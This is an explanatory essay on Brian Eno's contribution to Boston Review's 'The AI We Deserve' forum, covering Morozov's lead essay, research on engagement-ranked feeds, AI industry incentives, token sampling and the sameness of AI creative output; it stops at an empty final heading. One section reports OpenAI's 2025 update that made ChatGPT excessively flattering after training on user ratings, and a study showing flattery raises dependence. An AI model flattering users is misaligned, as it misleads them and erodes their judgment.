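# Brian Eno's response in the Boston Review forum "The AI We Deserve"

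## The forum and the essay Eno was answering

"AI's Walking Dog" is a short essay about artificial intelligence by Brian Eno, the English musician and record producer. It is part of *The AI We Deserve*, a forum that the American magazine Boston Review published online on 4 December 2024. Evgeny Morozov, who writes on technology and politics, opened the forum with a long essay of the same title. Eight responses followed, beginning with Eno's, and Morozov then replied. The forum was about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The best known of these, ChatGPT, had by then been widely available for two years. It runs on a language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next.

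Boston Review's contents page lists the other respondents as Audrey Tang, Terry Winograd, Bruce Schneier with Nathan Sanders, Sarah Myers West with Amba Kak, Wendy Liu, Edward Ongweso Jr. and Brian Merchant. Tang had been Taiwan's first Minister of Digital Affairs, and Winograd is a Stanford computer scientist whose work Morozov discusses at length. The forum led the magazine's Fall 2024 issue, which went to press days before the US presidential election, according to Boston Review's *From the Editors* (2024). A book version came out in 2025, but sources give different publication dates. The trade listing for Haymarket Books' *AI Futures* (2025) gives 28 January for the paperback, while Haymarket Books (2025) gives 29 April on its own page, under a different ISBN.

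Eno, born in 1948, has spent some fifty years making music with systems that do part of the composing. At art school in the 1960s he followed Roy Ascott's "Groundcourse", a curriculum inspired by cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. In an interview by Jenkins (2010), *On Brian Eno and Barry Lyndon*, Geeta Dayal named a management book by the British cybernetician Stafford Beer as a major influence on him. After two albums with the rock band Roxy Music, Eno turned increasingly to pieces that more or less assemble themselves. In *Generative Music*, a talk in San Francisco, Eno (1996) explained how he had built one part of his album *Music for Airports*. He ran sung notes on tape loops of different lengths, one repeating every 23½ seconds, another after nearly 26 and a third after nearly 30, so that the notes kept combining in ways he had not planned.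 By the time of the talk he was also using Koan, a program in which the composer sets about 150 parameters and the computer chooses within the ranges they allow. In *Music of the Future*, Eno (1996) called the result "generative music", a name he thought he had coined. So he was not suspicious of machines that compose when he came to AI. He also already knew his host, Morozov, who mentions their shared interest in cybernetics and Beer in an earlier interview, *Brian Eno on NFTs and Automatism*.

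### Morozov's question

Morozov begins the lead essay (Boston Review, 2024) by sorting critics of AI into two camps. Those he calls realists hold that AI is here to stay and want it better governed. They ask for more openness about models and data, open-source rivals to the big companies, or public services alongside the private ones. The refuseniks reject AI as tainted by its origins in Cold War computing. To them, making it democratic would be like trying to turn a British gentlemen's club into a workers' library. Morozov thinks both camps, whether they accept or condemn the AI that exists, mistakenly treat it as the only AI there could have been.

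Morozov replaces their quarrel with a deliberately utopian question. If computer scientists could have been shielded from the influence of the Cold War, what more democratic and less military research programme might they have followed? He wants to judge present-day AI by the answer, so he must first say what the Cold War programme left out.

Morozov answers that the founders of AI equated intelligence with reaching goals. His first example is the General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote in 1957 with support from the RAND Corporation. The program used means-ends analysis, comparing the present state of a problem with the desired one and looking for a step that would narrow the gap. This worked well when the goal was clear, the rules stayed fixed and the program could try many times. Neural networks, the rival line of research, eventually won out and underlie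 today's language models, but Morozov finds the same focus on goals there. One proposed use for the Perceptron, an early network for recognising patterns, was to pick out enemy targets in satellite pictures.

This kind of thinking is generally called instrumental reason. It takes a goal as given and looks for the most efficient means to it. Morozov notes that it was also the daily work of clerks and administrators at the corporations, government bodies and military that backed early AI because they wanted control and productivity. He calls these backers the Efficiency Lobby. Simon had tried to build a science of public administration before he turned to a science of intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later remarked with some satisfaction that the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade physicists, biologists and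 psychologists on advisory committees.

Morozov argues that even the dissenters worked within this framework. In the 1980s Winograd gave up trying to reproduce human intelligence and tried to support it instead. With Fernando Flores he built the Coordinator, office software in which users marked a message as a request, a promise or an order so that colleagues would know how to respond. Morozov grants that this was a real change of direction, but says the software was still meant to help people reach goals they had already set.

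Morozov's own account suggests that the Cold War is less to blame for this than his framing implies. He says that funding explains part of the fixation on goals, but that a "deeper reason" lies in what AI inherited from cybernetics, whose pioneers wanted to know how a thermostat or a guided missile could behave as if it had a purpose. Computer scientists in a calmer decade might have inherited the same idea. Morozov also quotes an AI researcher who wrote in 1997 that if the field had served the military, its master had been "wildly indulgent". He takes the remark as a challenge to explain why so much freedom produced so few radical ideas, but it is equally consistent with the view that the researchers were pursuing what interested them. The thought experiment is more convincing as a standard for judging AI than as an account of its history.

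### Storm's stone

Morozov illustrates the missing kind of intelligence with an obscure essay by Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941, electrocuted while installing a transmitter for the US Army. The essay, which the *Colorado Quarterly* published twelve years later, distinguishes two ways of making things. In one, design, the maker starts from a goal, such as a building, and selects the materials that best serve it.

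Storm called the other way eolithism, after "eoliths", stones that Stone Age people supposedly picked up and used with little or no shaping. He imagines a man strolling through a field of stones, well fed, "thinking preferably about nothing at all", when he notices one that might do for a spearhead. The project of making a spear begins only then. If the shaping goes wrong, the man can turn the stone to some other use that occurs to him. The purpose comes from finding the object and can change as the work proceeds. Archaeologists now doubt that people shaped or used most eoliths, but Morozov rightly says that this doesn't undermine the idea. Storm saw the same spirit in children's play and in the junkman. He did not think that people or societies outgrow it, but he thought that an engineering education trains it out of people.

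Morozov derives from this the idea of ecological reason, an open-ended intelligence in which people discover purposes through their dealings with their surroundings. He claims that no machine could exercise it, even in principle, and compares asking one to do so to giving it a Rorschach inkblot test. The machine might well produce answers, having learned from many human ones, but they would be hollow because nobody has brought it up in a society where reading the blot means something. This is an argument from analogy, and it will not persuade readers who think that meaning lies in how words are used, whatever the user's history. Little in the rest of the essay depends on it. Morozov goes on to ask the practical question of whether AI tools can help *people* exercise ecological reason.

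### The language app

Morozov's evidence is an app he made to help him study languages. It connected three AI services to write short stories around the words he kept forgetting and read them aloud in a native speaker's voice. It could produce sixty stories, with hours of audio in six languages, in fifteen minutes. Morozov didn't know how to program, but he made the app in less than an afternoon because ChatGPT wrote the code.

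Morozov says he began the project without a problem to solve, which matters for the argument. While using one of the three services, he noticed a feature and wondered whether he could connect it to the other two. This was his equivalent of the stone the wanderer finds in the field. ChatGPT let him test the hunch immediately, so he compares it to a workshop where the wanderer takes a find to see what it is good for. He thinks the AI of the 1980s could not have been used this way, because its programs followed rules that experts had written down and rejected requests outside those rules. A language model draws on statistical patterns in its data and will attempt nearly anything, though it sometimes makes things up. Nobody has fixed its purpose in advance, which leaves room for experiment.

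Morozov then lists what spoils it. All three services charge, and the one that turns text into speech cost him $99 a month. Venture capital keeps even these prices down, and he suspects that they don't cover the energy the systems consume. He compares this to someone buying the stonefield and putting up a ticket booth. The arrangement is also lonely. Each learner generates a private stock of stories, when many could share the same ones for a fraction of the energy, much as people drive separate cars where a train would do. OpenAI has no reason to encourage sharing, because it earns money on every query sent through its programming interface, even one asking for the capital of the United Kingdom. Users therefore approach the technology as separate consumers, or as small entrepreneurs looking for an advantage, and seldom as the carefree wanderer of Storm's essay.

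The complaint about incentives is a good one, and it does not need the energy figures that Morozov lacks. His app supports his argument less well. He first praises it for raising his productivity and says that it "redefines efficiency itself", but some pages later he presents it as an example of thinking without a goal. Both descriptions may be true, because something found by accident can turn out to be efficient. But then a single afternoon's work can involve both kinds of reason, and it is hard to say which kind any given tool represents. One man's hobby project also cannot show how most people use ChatGPT.

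Morozov extends his point about incentives by comparing AI to markets. Markets, like AI, are supposed to offer one method for every kind of problem. Anyone who wanted a shopping list rewritten as a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, could always have paid a person to do it. But markets often fail, and they make poor use of knowledge that nobody can turn into a business. He argues that as long as a few companies control AI, trusting it with society's big problems is much the same as trusting the market with them.

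### Chile, Argentina and the political conclusion

Morozov looks to Latin America in the 1970s for people who tried something else. Salvador Allende's government in Chile wanted workers to manage key industries as well as own them, and it began a computer system, Project Cybersyn, to help. The new managers were to use an Operations Room, fitted with charts and statistical tools, to run daily business and debate alternatives for a firm, an industry or the whole country. Flores, later Winograd's partner, commissioned the project as a minister. Allende's government also brought in Stafford Beer, according to More Dark Than Shark, an online archive of writing on Eno. Beer links the project to Eno, a connection Morozov leaves out of the essay.

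Scientists at Argentina's Bariloche Foundation used computers to dispute the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, particularly the idea that poor countries had to make sacrifices to save rich ones. Oscar Varsavsky, a scientist turned activist, modelled several "styles" of development, including "authoritarian", "company-centric", "creative", "people-centric" and "hippie", so that citizens could compare what each would require and provide. He used the computer as a workshop for a whole society, much as one language learner had used ChatGPT.

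Morozov says these groups posed the problem politically first and technologically second, and he contrasts them with American admirers of Storm who did not. The MIT Media Lab began in a playful spirit, took money from corporations and the Pentagon, and in his view ended up supplying selling points for gadgets. The Latin American cases only weakly support his argument, though. A coup overthrew Allende, so nobody learned whether Cybersyn would have changed how Chileans worked and argued, and Morozov describes the system as partly a tool of instrumental reason. The cases do show that people who worked with computers under different masters thought of different uses for the computers, which is enough to answer the utopian question.

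He concludes in the Boston Review essay that democratic AI requires actual democracy, which cheaper or more transparent models will not supply. He would like public and cooperative alternatives to the commercial services. These might collect thousands of half-finished apps like his own and put them to common use. He would also like ecological reason to become a research programme in its own right, with language models as only one of its possible tools. He believes neither will get the resources it needs without "a radical political project", which he does not describe in detail.

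Eno's response, about two pages long, begins by agreeing that AI has much to offer and that the circumstances of its development explain why it has served the public so poorly. He then argues that companies that exist to make a profit will build different things from those run for the public good, and he takes social media as a warning of what AI may become. His second argument comes from his own work. He has tried AI programs that write songs and make pictures, and he finds that they devalue the process of making things, where for him much of the worth of art lies. They also hide where their output came from, who made it and why. The dog in his title is Samuel Johnson's, which walks badly on its hind legs but impresses people because it can do so at all.

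## Eno's first case: social media and companies run for profit

In *Walden*, Henry David Thoreau advised his readers to beware of all enterprises that require new clothes. Eno begins his response, which More Dark Than Shark reproduces with the rest of the Boston Review forum, by suggesting that they should now beware of enterprises that require venture capital. This is the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership and the hope of very large gains. AI itself worries him less than "who owns it, and what they want to do with it". His argument has four steps:

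1. A company run mainly for profit produces very different results from one run for the public good.
2. Social media companies, which set out to "maximize engagement", show how harmful the results can be.
3. AI has the same kind of owners.
4. AI will therefore probably do similar harm, and Eno thinks it has already begun to.

Engagement means the clicks, replies, shares and hours that a service gets from its users. Advertisers pay for that attention, so Eno treats "maximize engagement" as code for maximising profit, and he blames it for the hostility of social media. Apart from advertising, he argues that companies chasing market share must release products as fast as they can, even if they have not understood what those products will do to society.

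Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whom Eno singles out for criticism, rejects the first step. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he argues that markets serve the public even if no one is well intentioned, because a seller who disappoints buyers must change or go out of business. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. But an average across many technologies can't show that any particular one did more good than harm. The point about disappointed buyers also fits social media poorly, since the buyers there are mostly advertisers. Users pay nothing, and a feed that makes them miserable can still sell advertisements.

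### What ranking for engagement does

Eno offers no evidence about social media beyond what his readers already know, but several research teams have tested how the ranking of posts affects people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing what he objects to, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for users with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking picked more angry posts and more attacks on political opponents, and readers said these made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the hostility fell, though users might then have seen more from people who already agreed with them.

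Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether what people see in their feeds changes how they feel about the opposing party. They built a browser extension that reordered feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by just over two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when users saw less of this material and colder when they saw more. The effect was similar for supporters of both parties.

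Two points is a small change, though it took only ten days. Nobody knows whether it would have grown over a year or vanished within a week. Together with the Twitter audit, the experiment makes Eno's mechanism plausible: ranking for engagement shows people more hostile material, which makes them a little more hostile.

The largest experiment of this kind gives less support. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a study done with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed while others kept the usual ranking, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time there, so the ranking evidently did what the company wanted. They saw less abuse on Facebook, but more political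 material and more from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. The change had no significant effect on their political knowledge or on how polarised they were.

This result does not rule out that the companies' ranking does harm. Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranking in the experiment may have been milder than usual. Three months without ranking may also be too short to undo the effects of years with it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found some support for this second explanation. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched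 away from it showed no comparable shift in the other direction. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Yet neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the other party, which is the kind of harm Eno has in mind.

It is also unclear how far the pursuit of profit explains the shift on X. Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022, has strong political views, and an experiment on users can't show why a feed ranks posts as it does. An owner may want to make money, influence politics, or both, but the two motives pose different problems. Eno's phrase about what the owners want covers both motives, but his argument about engagement deals only with profit.

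The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Eno's second step. Engagement ranking shows people more hostility than they ask for, and this can slightly affect their feelings. The evidence does not establish that two words in a company's instructions were "all that was needed" to ruin social media. None of these experiments varied who owned the network, so they don't test his first step. A proper test would compare similar networks, with similar users, under commercial and public ownership, and no such pair exists on a large scale.

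### From feeds to chatbots

Some AI companies have the owners Eno has in mind. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models, Google owns YouTube, and Musk controls both X and the AI developer xAI. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, also sat on Meta's board, as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, did not grow out of social networks, so for them the comparison depends on whether they have similar reasons to hold people's attention.

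An episode in April 2025 suggests that they can. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

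Both of Eno's mechanisms are visible here. The company relied on a measure of what users liked in the moment, and it released the product despite a warning about something it could not yet measure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, have since shown why the temptation to release flattering models will last. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. But OpenAI reversed the change in less than a week and published an account of its mistake. A company that cared only about engagement would have had less reason to do so, although public ridicule must also have influenced the decision.

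Advertising strengthens the resemblance to social media. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and said that it did not design ChatGPT to maximise time spent on it. It may keep to this, but selling advertisements beside conversations gives it a reason to want longer ones, which it did not have when it relied on subscriptions. Anthropic responded by promising to keep advertisements out of Claude, so companies run for profit can make different choices.

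Much of the money in AI comes from subscribers and business customers. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in no extra money by using a chatbot all night, and each additional answer uses computing power the company must pay for. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from business customers. A firm that buys a model to write software mostly wants software that works, and it has staff who can check. These customers resemble the buyers in Andreessen's account more than the users of a free social network do. The incentives aren't perfect, since companies need subscribers to want to renew, and Morozov's complaint about companies that charge by the query applies to business customers too. Still, "maximize engagement" describes only part of the AI industry, whereas it described nearly all of Facebook's business.

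AI also differs from social media in that some models have downloadable weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without going through its maker. The best of these models trail the leading closed ones by some months, but they are good enough for a great deal of work. Social media had nothing comparable, because most of the value of a social network lies in the other people who use it. A copy of its software is of little use to someone who wants to leave, whereas a language model is useful even to one person running it on a private machine.

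Releasing a model's weights reduces owners' control over how people use AI more than their control over what gets built. Training a leading model costs so much that the organisations releasing weights are mostly large or well-funded companies with their own commercial reasons for doing so. Eno's warning about enterprises that require venture capital applies to them too.

### Do the owners deny the risks?

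Eno says Andreessen and others in West Coast technology play down "even the possibility of any downsides" and dismiss such concerns as "safety-ism". He wishes there had been a few more "safety-ists" when companies designed social media algorithms.

Andreessen's own essays are more mixed than that. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) concedes that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a moral panic may contain a legitimate concern. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs noted in an annotated copy that Andreessen gives a long list of benefits but no list of these bad outcomes. In a later passage, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), Andreessen dismisses four common fears as "not actually real": that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or greatly increase inequality. He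 accepts a fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. He therefore acknowledges some downsides but rejects the social harm that Eno fears most.

Eno's description of Andreessen's tone is fairer. *Why AI Will Save the World* describes AI safety experts as "paid to be doomers". In the manifesto, published four months later, Andreessen calls any death that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder". His list of enemies of progress, as quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, includes "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", though not "safety-ism". Axios noted that this seemed inconsistent with his own position, since his firm had a written code of ethics and Meta, on whose board he served, employed a large trust and safety staff.

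Andreessen takes a more interesting objection to regulation from the history of Prohibition. Sincere reformers, the "Baptists", wanted to ban alcohol for the public's sake, while bootleggers got rich from the ban. He expects AI laws to go the same way, with big companies using public fear to get rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. Like Eno, he worries about a few companies controlling AI, but he thinks safety rules would cause this, a possibility Eno does not consider.

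By late 2026 it was no longer plausible to say that the people running AI companies denied AI's dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is the same argument Andreessen makes about bootleggers.

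Other critics thought the company's conduct was inconsistent with its warnings. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary.

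This counts against what Eno wrote about denial, at least as a description of the whole industry, but it supports his larger argument. If executives believe that a technology is dangerous and build it as fast as they can anyway, better-informed executives will not solve the problem. Something in their situation keeps them going, and commercial pressure is an obvious candidate. Anthropic has long given a different reason, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who worry about safety to be at the front. That reason may be sincere, but every competitor can give it too.

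### Eno's later versions

Eno has since moved closer to this explanation. In 2025 he told Zane Lowe of Apple Music that his biggest problem with AI was that "the same few people" own it, a problem "not intrinsic" to AI itself. Simpson reports in *In terms of what it's done to societies, it's been a catastrophe* that Eno had less and less interest in what these people thought and more and more criticisms of what their work had done. He was slightly kinder to social media than in the forum, calling it a catastrophe for societies but "mildly useful at the same time".

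He went further in an Associated Press interview, which the Georgia radio station WGAU carried as *Brian Eno on relaunching Opal Records, 'Music for Airports,' AI and Palestine* (2026). He said he was fascinated by the possibility of working with AI, but that its owners were "some of the worst people" to control something so powerful. He objected to their moral and social values, and said the companies are so intent on money that they compete in ways that have little to do with what benefits the world.

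Competition explains what happened in 2026 better than bad character does, because it would constrain even a decent owner. But it also makes Eno's remedy harder to find, because a public laboratory racing a rival, or a government racing another government, might take the same shortcuts even with no profit to make. The Cold War programmes that Morozov describes did not have to make a profit.

Eno told the Associated Press that the public needs to be involved while a technology is still emerging. Otherwise, he said, people end up in the present "ludicrous situation", where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are too powerful for anyone to understand. *Brian Eno prepara 12 album di inediti e bacchetta Ed Sheeran* (2026), OndaRock's Italian account of the interview, reports that he blamed this on a serious failure of regulation. Regulation differs from new ownership because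 it leaves companies in private hands but limits what they can do. Amodei was asking for regulation in some form.

Eno doesn't say in his response who should own AI instead, whether a state body, a cooperative or a charity, and Winograd doubted that government control would be an improvement. OpenAI's history shows why the choice matters. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm because it could not raise enough in donations to pay for the computing it wanted. This illustrates Eno's line about venture capital well, but it also suggests that a public-spirited founding purpose is not enough, because anyone who owns AI for the public good will need a way to pay for the computers.

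## Eno's second case: making songs and pictures with AI

Eno's objection to the owners of AI could apply to many technologies. His second case is about the tools themselves, and he bases it on using them. He tried programs for writing songs and making pictures, though he doesn't name them or describe anything they made. He found them intriguing and boring at once, and they left him feeling much as he does after eating a lot of sweets when hungry. To get anything surprising and beautiful, he says, you have to write your prompts with extreme care and rule out each cliché in advance, such as rhyming "moon" with "June". Then you have to filter the results just as strictly, and now and again something unexpected comes out.

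In 2025 he described the boredom to the podcast host Ezra Klein, in *A Breath of Fresh Air With Brian Eno*. As a boy painting in watercolour, he noticed that his brush water ended every day the same purplish brown, whatever colours he had used. He called it "munge", and he sees it over everything he makes with ChatGPT. The first result astonishes him, and half an hour later he is bored. He also said that he hadn't done much of this, so his judgment, though experienced, rests on few trials.

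Eno objects that the tools let people skip the process of making a work and that they hide its provenance, the backstory that shapes how we feel about it. He adds that the machine has no intentions and, like Johnson's dog, doesn't know what it is doing. He also doubts that a system built to take "the next most probable step" can surprise anyone, except by its speed and volume.

Eno thinks AI could be very useful to artists if it spotted patterns in their work and pointed them out, or nudged them into territory that is "unfamiliar and yet interestingly connected". He bases this on the good results he had, before AI, with crude randomising procedures and Markov chain generators. But those generators, like AI, choose by probability, so his doubt about surprise is the natural place to begin.

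### Probable steps and improbable results

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is the "temperature", a setting the operator chooses. The program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

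Suppose a song needs a rhyme for "moon", and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "June" a probability of 81%, "tune" 16% and "strewn" 3%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 61%, 27% and 12%. At 0.5, "June" rises to 96%. The program always picks the most probable token, as Eno supposes it does, only as the temperature approaches zero. Many operators also use a cut-off called top-p. With top-p set to 0.9, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90% and discards the rest, so "strewn" could never appear at a temperature of 1.

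A verse can be a very unlikely sequence of words without being interesting or original. If a model draws twenty tokens in a row, enough for a line or two of a song, and each had a probability of one half, the probability of that exact sequence is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Twenty coin tosses produce an equally unlikely sequence, and nobody finds it interesting. Verses with different words may also share the same idea, such as comparing love to a rose.

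Eno told Klein that ChatGPT uses things according to how frequently they have appeared. That roughly describes a simple word-counting program, but a language model's probabilities depend on the whole passage so far, and most long passages have never appeared before, so a probable token isn't necessarily a common one. Developers also train models further, on human ratings or on whether an answer is correct, which moves the probabilities away from the frequencies in the original text.

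### Why Markov chains pleased him

Markov chain generators are named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 published a count of how vowels and consonants follow one another in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. To make one for music, a composer records how often each note in a tune follows another. If half the Cs lead to E, a quarter to D and a quarter to G, the generator picks the note after C with those odds. It then picks the next note in the same way, using only the note it has just picked and none of the earlier ones.

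In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon did the same with English words, using only a book. He picked a word, turned to another page, read until he found the word again and wrote down the next one. One of his results begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of adjacent words sounds natural, but the sentence as a whole makes little sense. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, a review essay on AI, traces today's systems to another of Shannon's experiments, from 1950.

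A language model that can take in only a limited stretch of text is technically also a Markov chain, with that whole stretch in place of the single note. Eno seems to accept that the difference is one of degree. When Klein asked whether "generative" means the same thing in generative music and generative AI, Eno said he thought it did, and added that his own techniques were much cruder and that mad billionaires didn't own them.

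The wind chimes Eno described to Klein show more clearly what he likes about the cruder systems. The wind determines when each chime sounds, but somebody chose the pitches and whether to use glass, bamboo or metal. Eno compares this to gardening, where you plant seeds and see what comes up. In a talk excerpted on Longreads, the designer Frank Chimero places him "beside" the machine, as someone who sets up a system with his own input. A Markov chain suits that way of working because the composer can feed it his own tune, understand every rule in it and enjoy the wrong turns that come from its short memory.

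These are good reasons to prefer a Markov chain, but none of them depends on probability. They also suggest a use of AI that Eno might enjoy. Someone could train a small model on only his unfinished pieces of music, of which he has about 11,000. That model would come close to the pattern-spotting tool he says he wants.

### How alike the results are

Whether AI output surprises people depends partly on how much it varies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times. They measured how close the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a motto for a page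 about success and wealth, two models from the same Chinese company both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", the kind of output Eno calls "Hallmark mediocrity".

The researchers used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which cuts off the least likely words. Cautious sampling doesn't explain everything, because 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8 when they raised the temperature to 2 and used a different cut-off.

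Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that such scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two or three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that better prompting reliably produced more variety, much as Eno's advice implies.

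Yet the same critics supplied one of the best illustrations of munge. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people might often say "river" too. A river wouldn't disappoint someone who asked only once, but it would keep coming up if they went on asking all afternoon, which may be why Eno's amazement wears off so fast.

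Models show a similar weakness in research. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six of them on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they would be poor at the filtering that Eno does by hand. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, described another Epoch test, in which models had to invent a machine-learning technique that performed as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

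Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against Eno. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which holds that a wave's most extreme focusing must be brief, so at a typical moment the wave is far less concentrated than at its peak. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, identifies a newly constructed auxiliary equation as the key to the proof. The proof contained an idea that specialists had not found in 35 years, so speed and volume can't account for that surprise.

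A computer can check whether a proof works, so developers can reward an unlikely step that succeeds and discard the thousands that fail. They can't check songs this way, because only listeners can judge whether a song is good, and listeners disagree. The proof therefore refutes Eno's general argument about probability, but his verdict on songwriting programs could still be right. Those programs may be dull because of what their developers reward, and developers could change that.

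### Getting the postcard instead of the holiday

Even the new mathematics gives some support to Eno's view of process. He complains that when he uses AI he learns almost nothing and then passes on his "non-learning to others". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the proof in October 2026, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote about several hundred papers that the company had released earlier that month. He had no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the papers' ideas, if and when they understood them. The theorems are true in the meantime, however, and people who only need to use them may not mind the lack of understanding.

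Eno thinks art is different because the learning is much of the point. In *What Art Does*, his 2025 book with Bette Adriaanse, he treats art as a grown-up form of play. He told Klein that children learn through play and adults play through art, trying out imaginary worlds and noticing how they feel about them. Someone who asks for a finished song misses most of that, which Eno compares in the forum to getting the postcard instead of the holiday.

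But writing careful prompts and sifting the results is also a process, and it gave him little pleasure. A passage in the book may explain why. In WNYC Studios' *Brian Eno Knows "What Art Does"* (2025), the interviewer Amanda Petrusich brought up the book's warning that a fixation on control makes a person's world very small. Eno replied that people willingly surrender to experiences such as love, art and religion. Prompting, as he describes it, is nearly all control. He has to keep steering the program away from clichés, when he would like it to take him somewhere.

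He also worries that AI makes work look finished too soon. He told Klein that the architect Rem Koolhaas calls this "the premature sheen". When Koolhaas's practice first used computers, half an hour's work could look like a splendid building, but this didn't help the architects design good ones. Eno later found them planning a complex in Texas with matchboxes, pens and packets of tissues. Because these didn't look like a building, the architects went back to asking what the place would be like to use.

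Another of his stories shows that the problem is older than AI. Yamaha told him that its bestselling DX7 synthesizer often came back for repair with the factory sounds untouched, because owners had never tried to program their own. Eno calls this mental laziness. He prefers to look for uses that a machine's makers never imagined, and has been trying to trick ChatGPT into "some sort of aberration". Curious musicians could still program the DX7, though, and they can experiment with AI tools too. AI can even let people begin something they couldn't otherwise have attempted, as it did for Morozov with his language app.

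All this concerns only the person who makes the work. Listeners don't take part in making a record, whether a person or an AI produced it, so Eno needs his claim about provenance to show that they lose something too.

### What a label does

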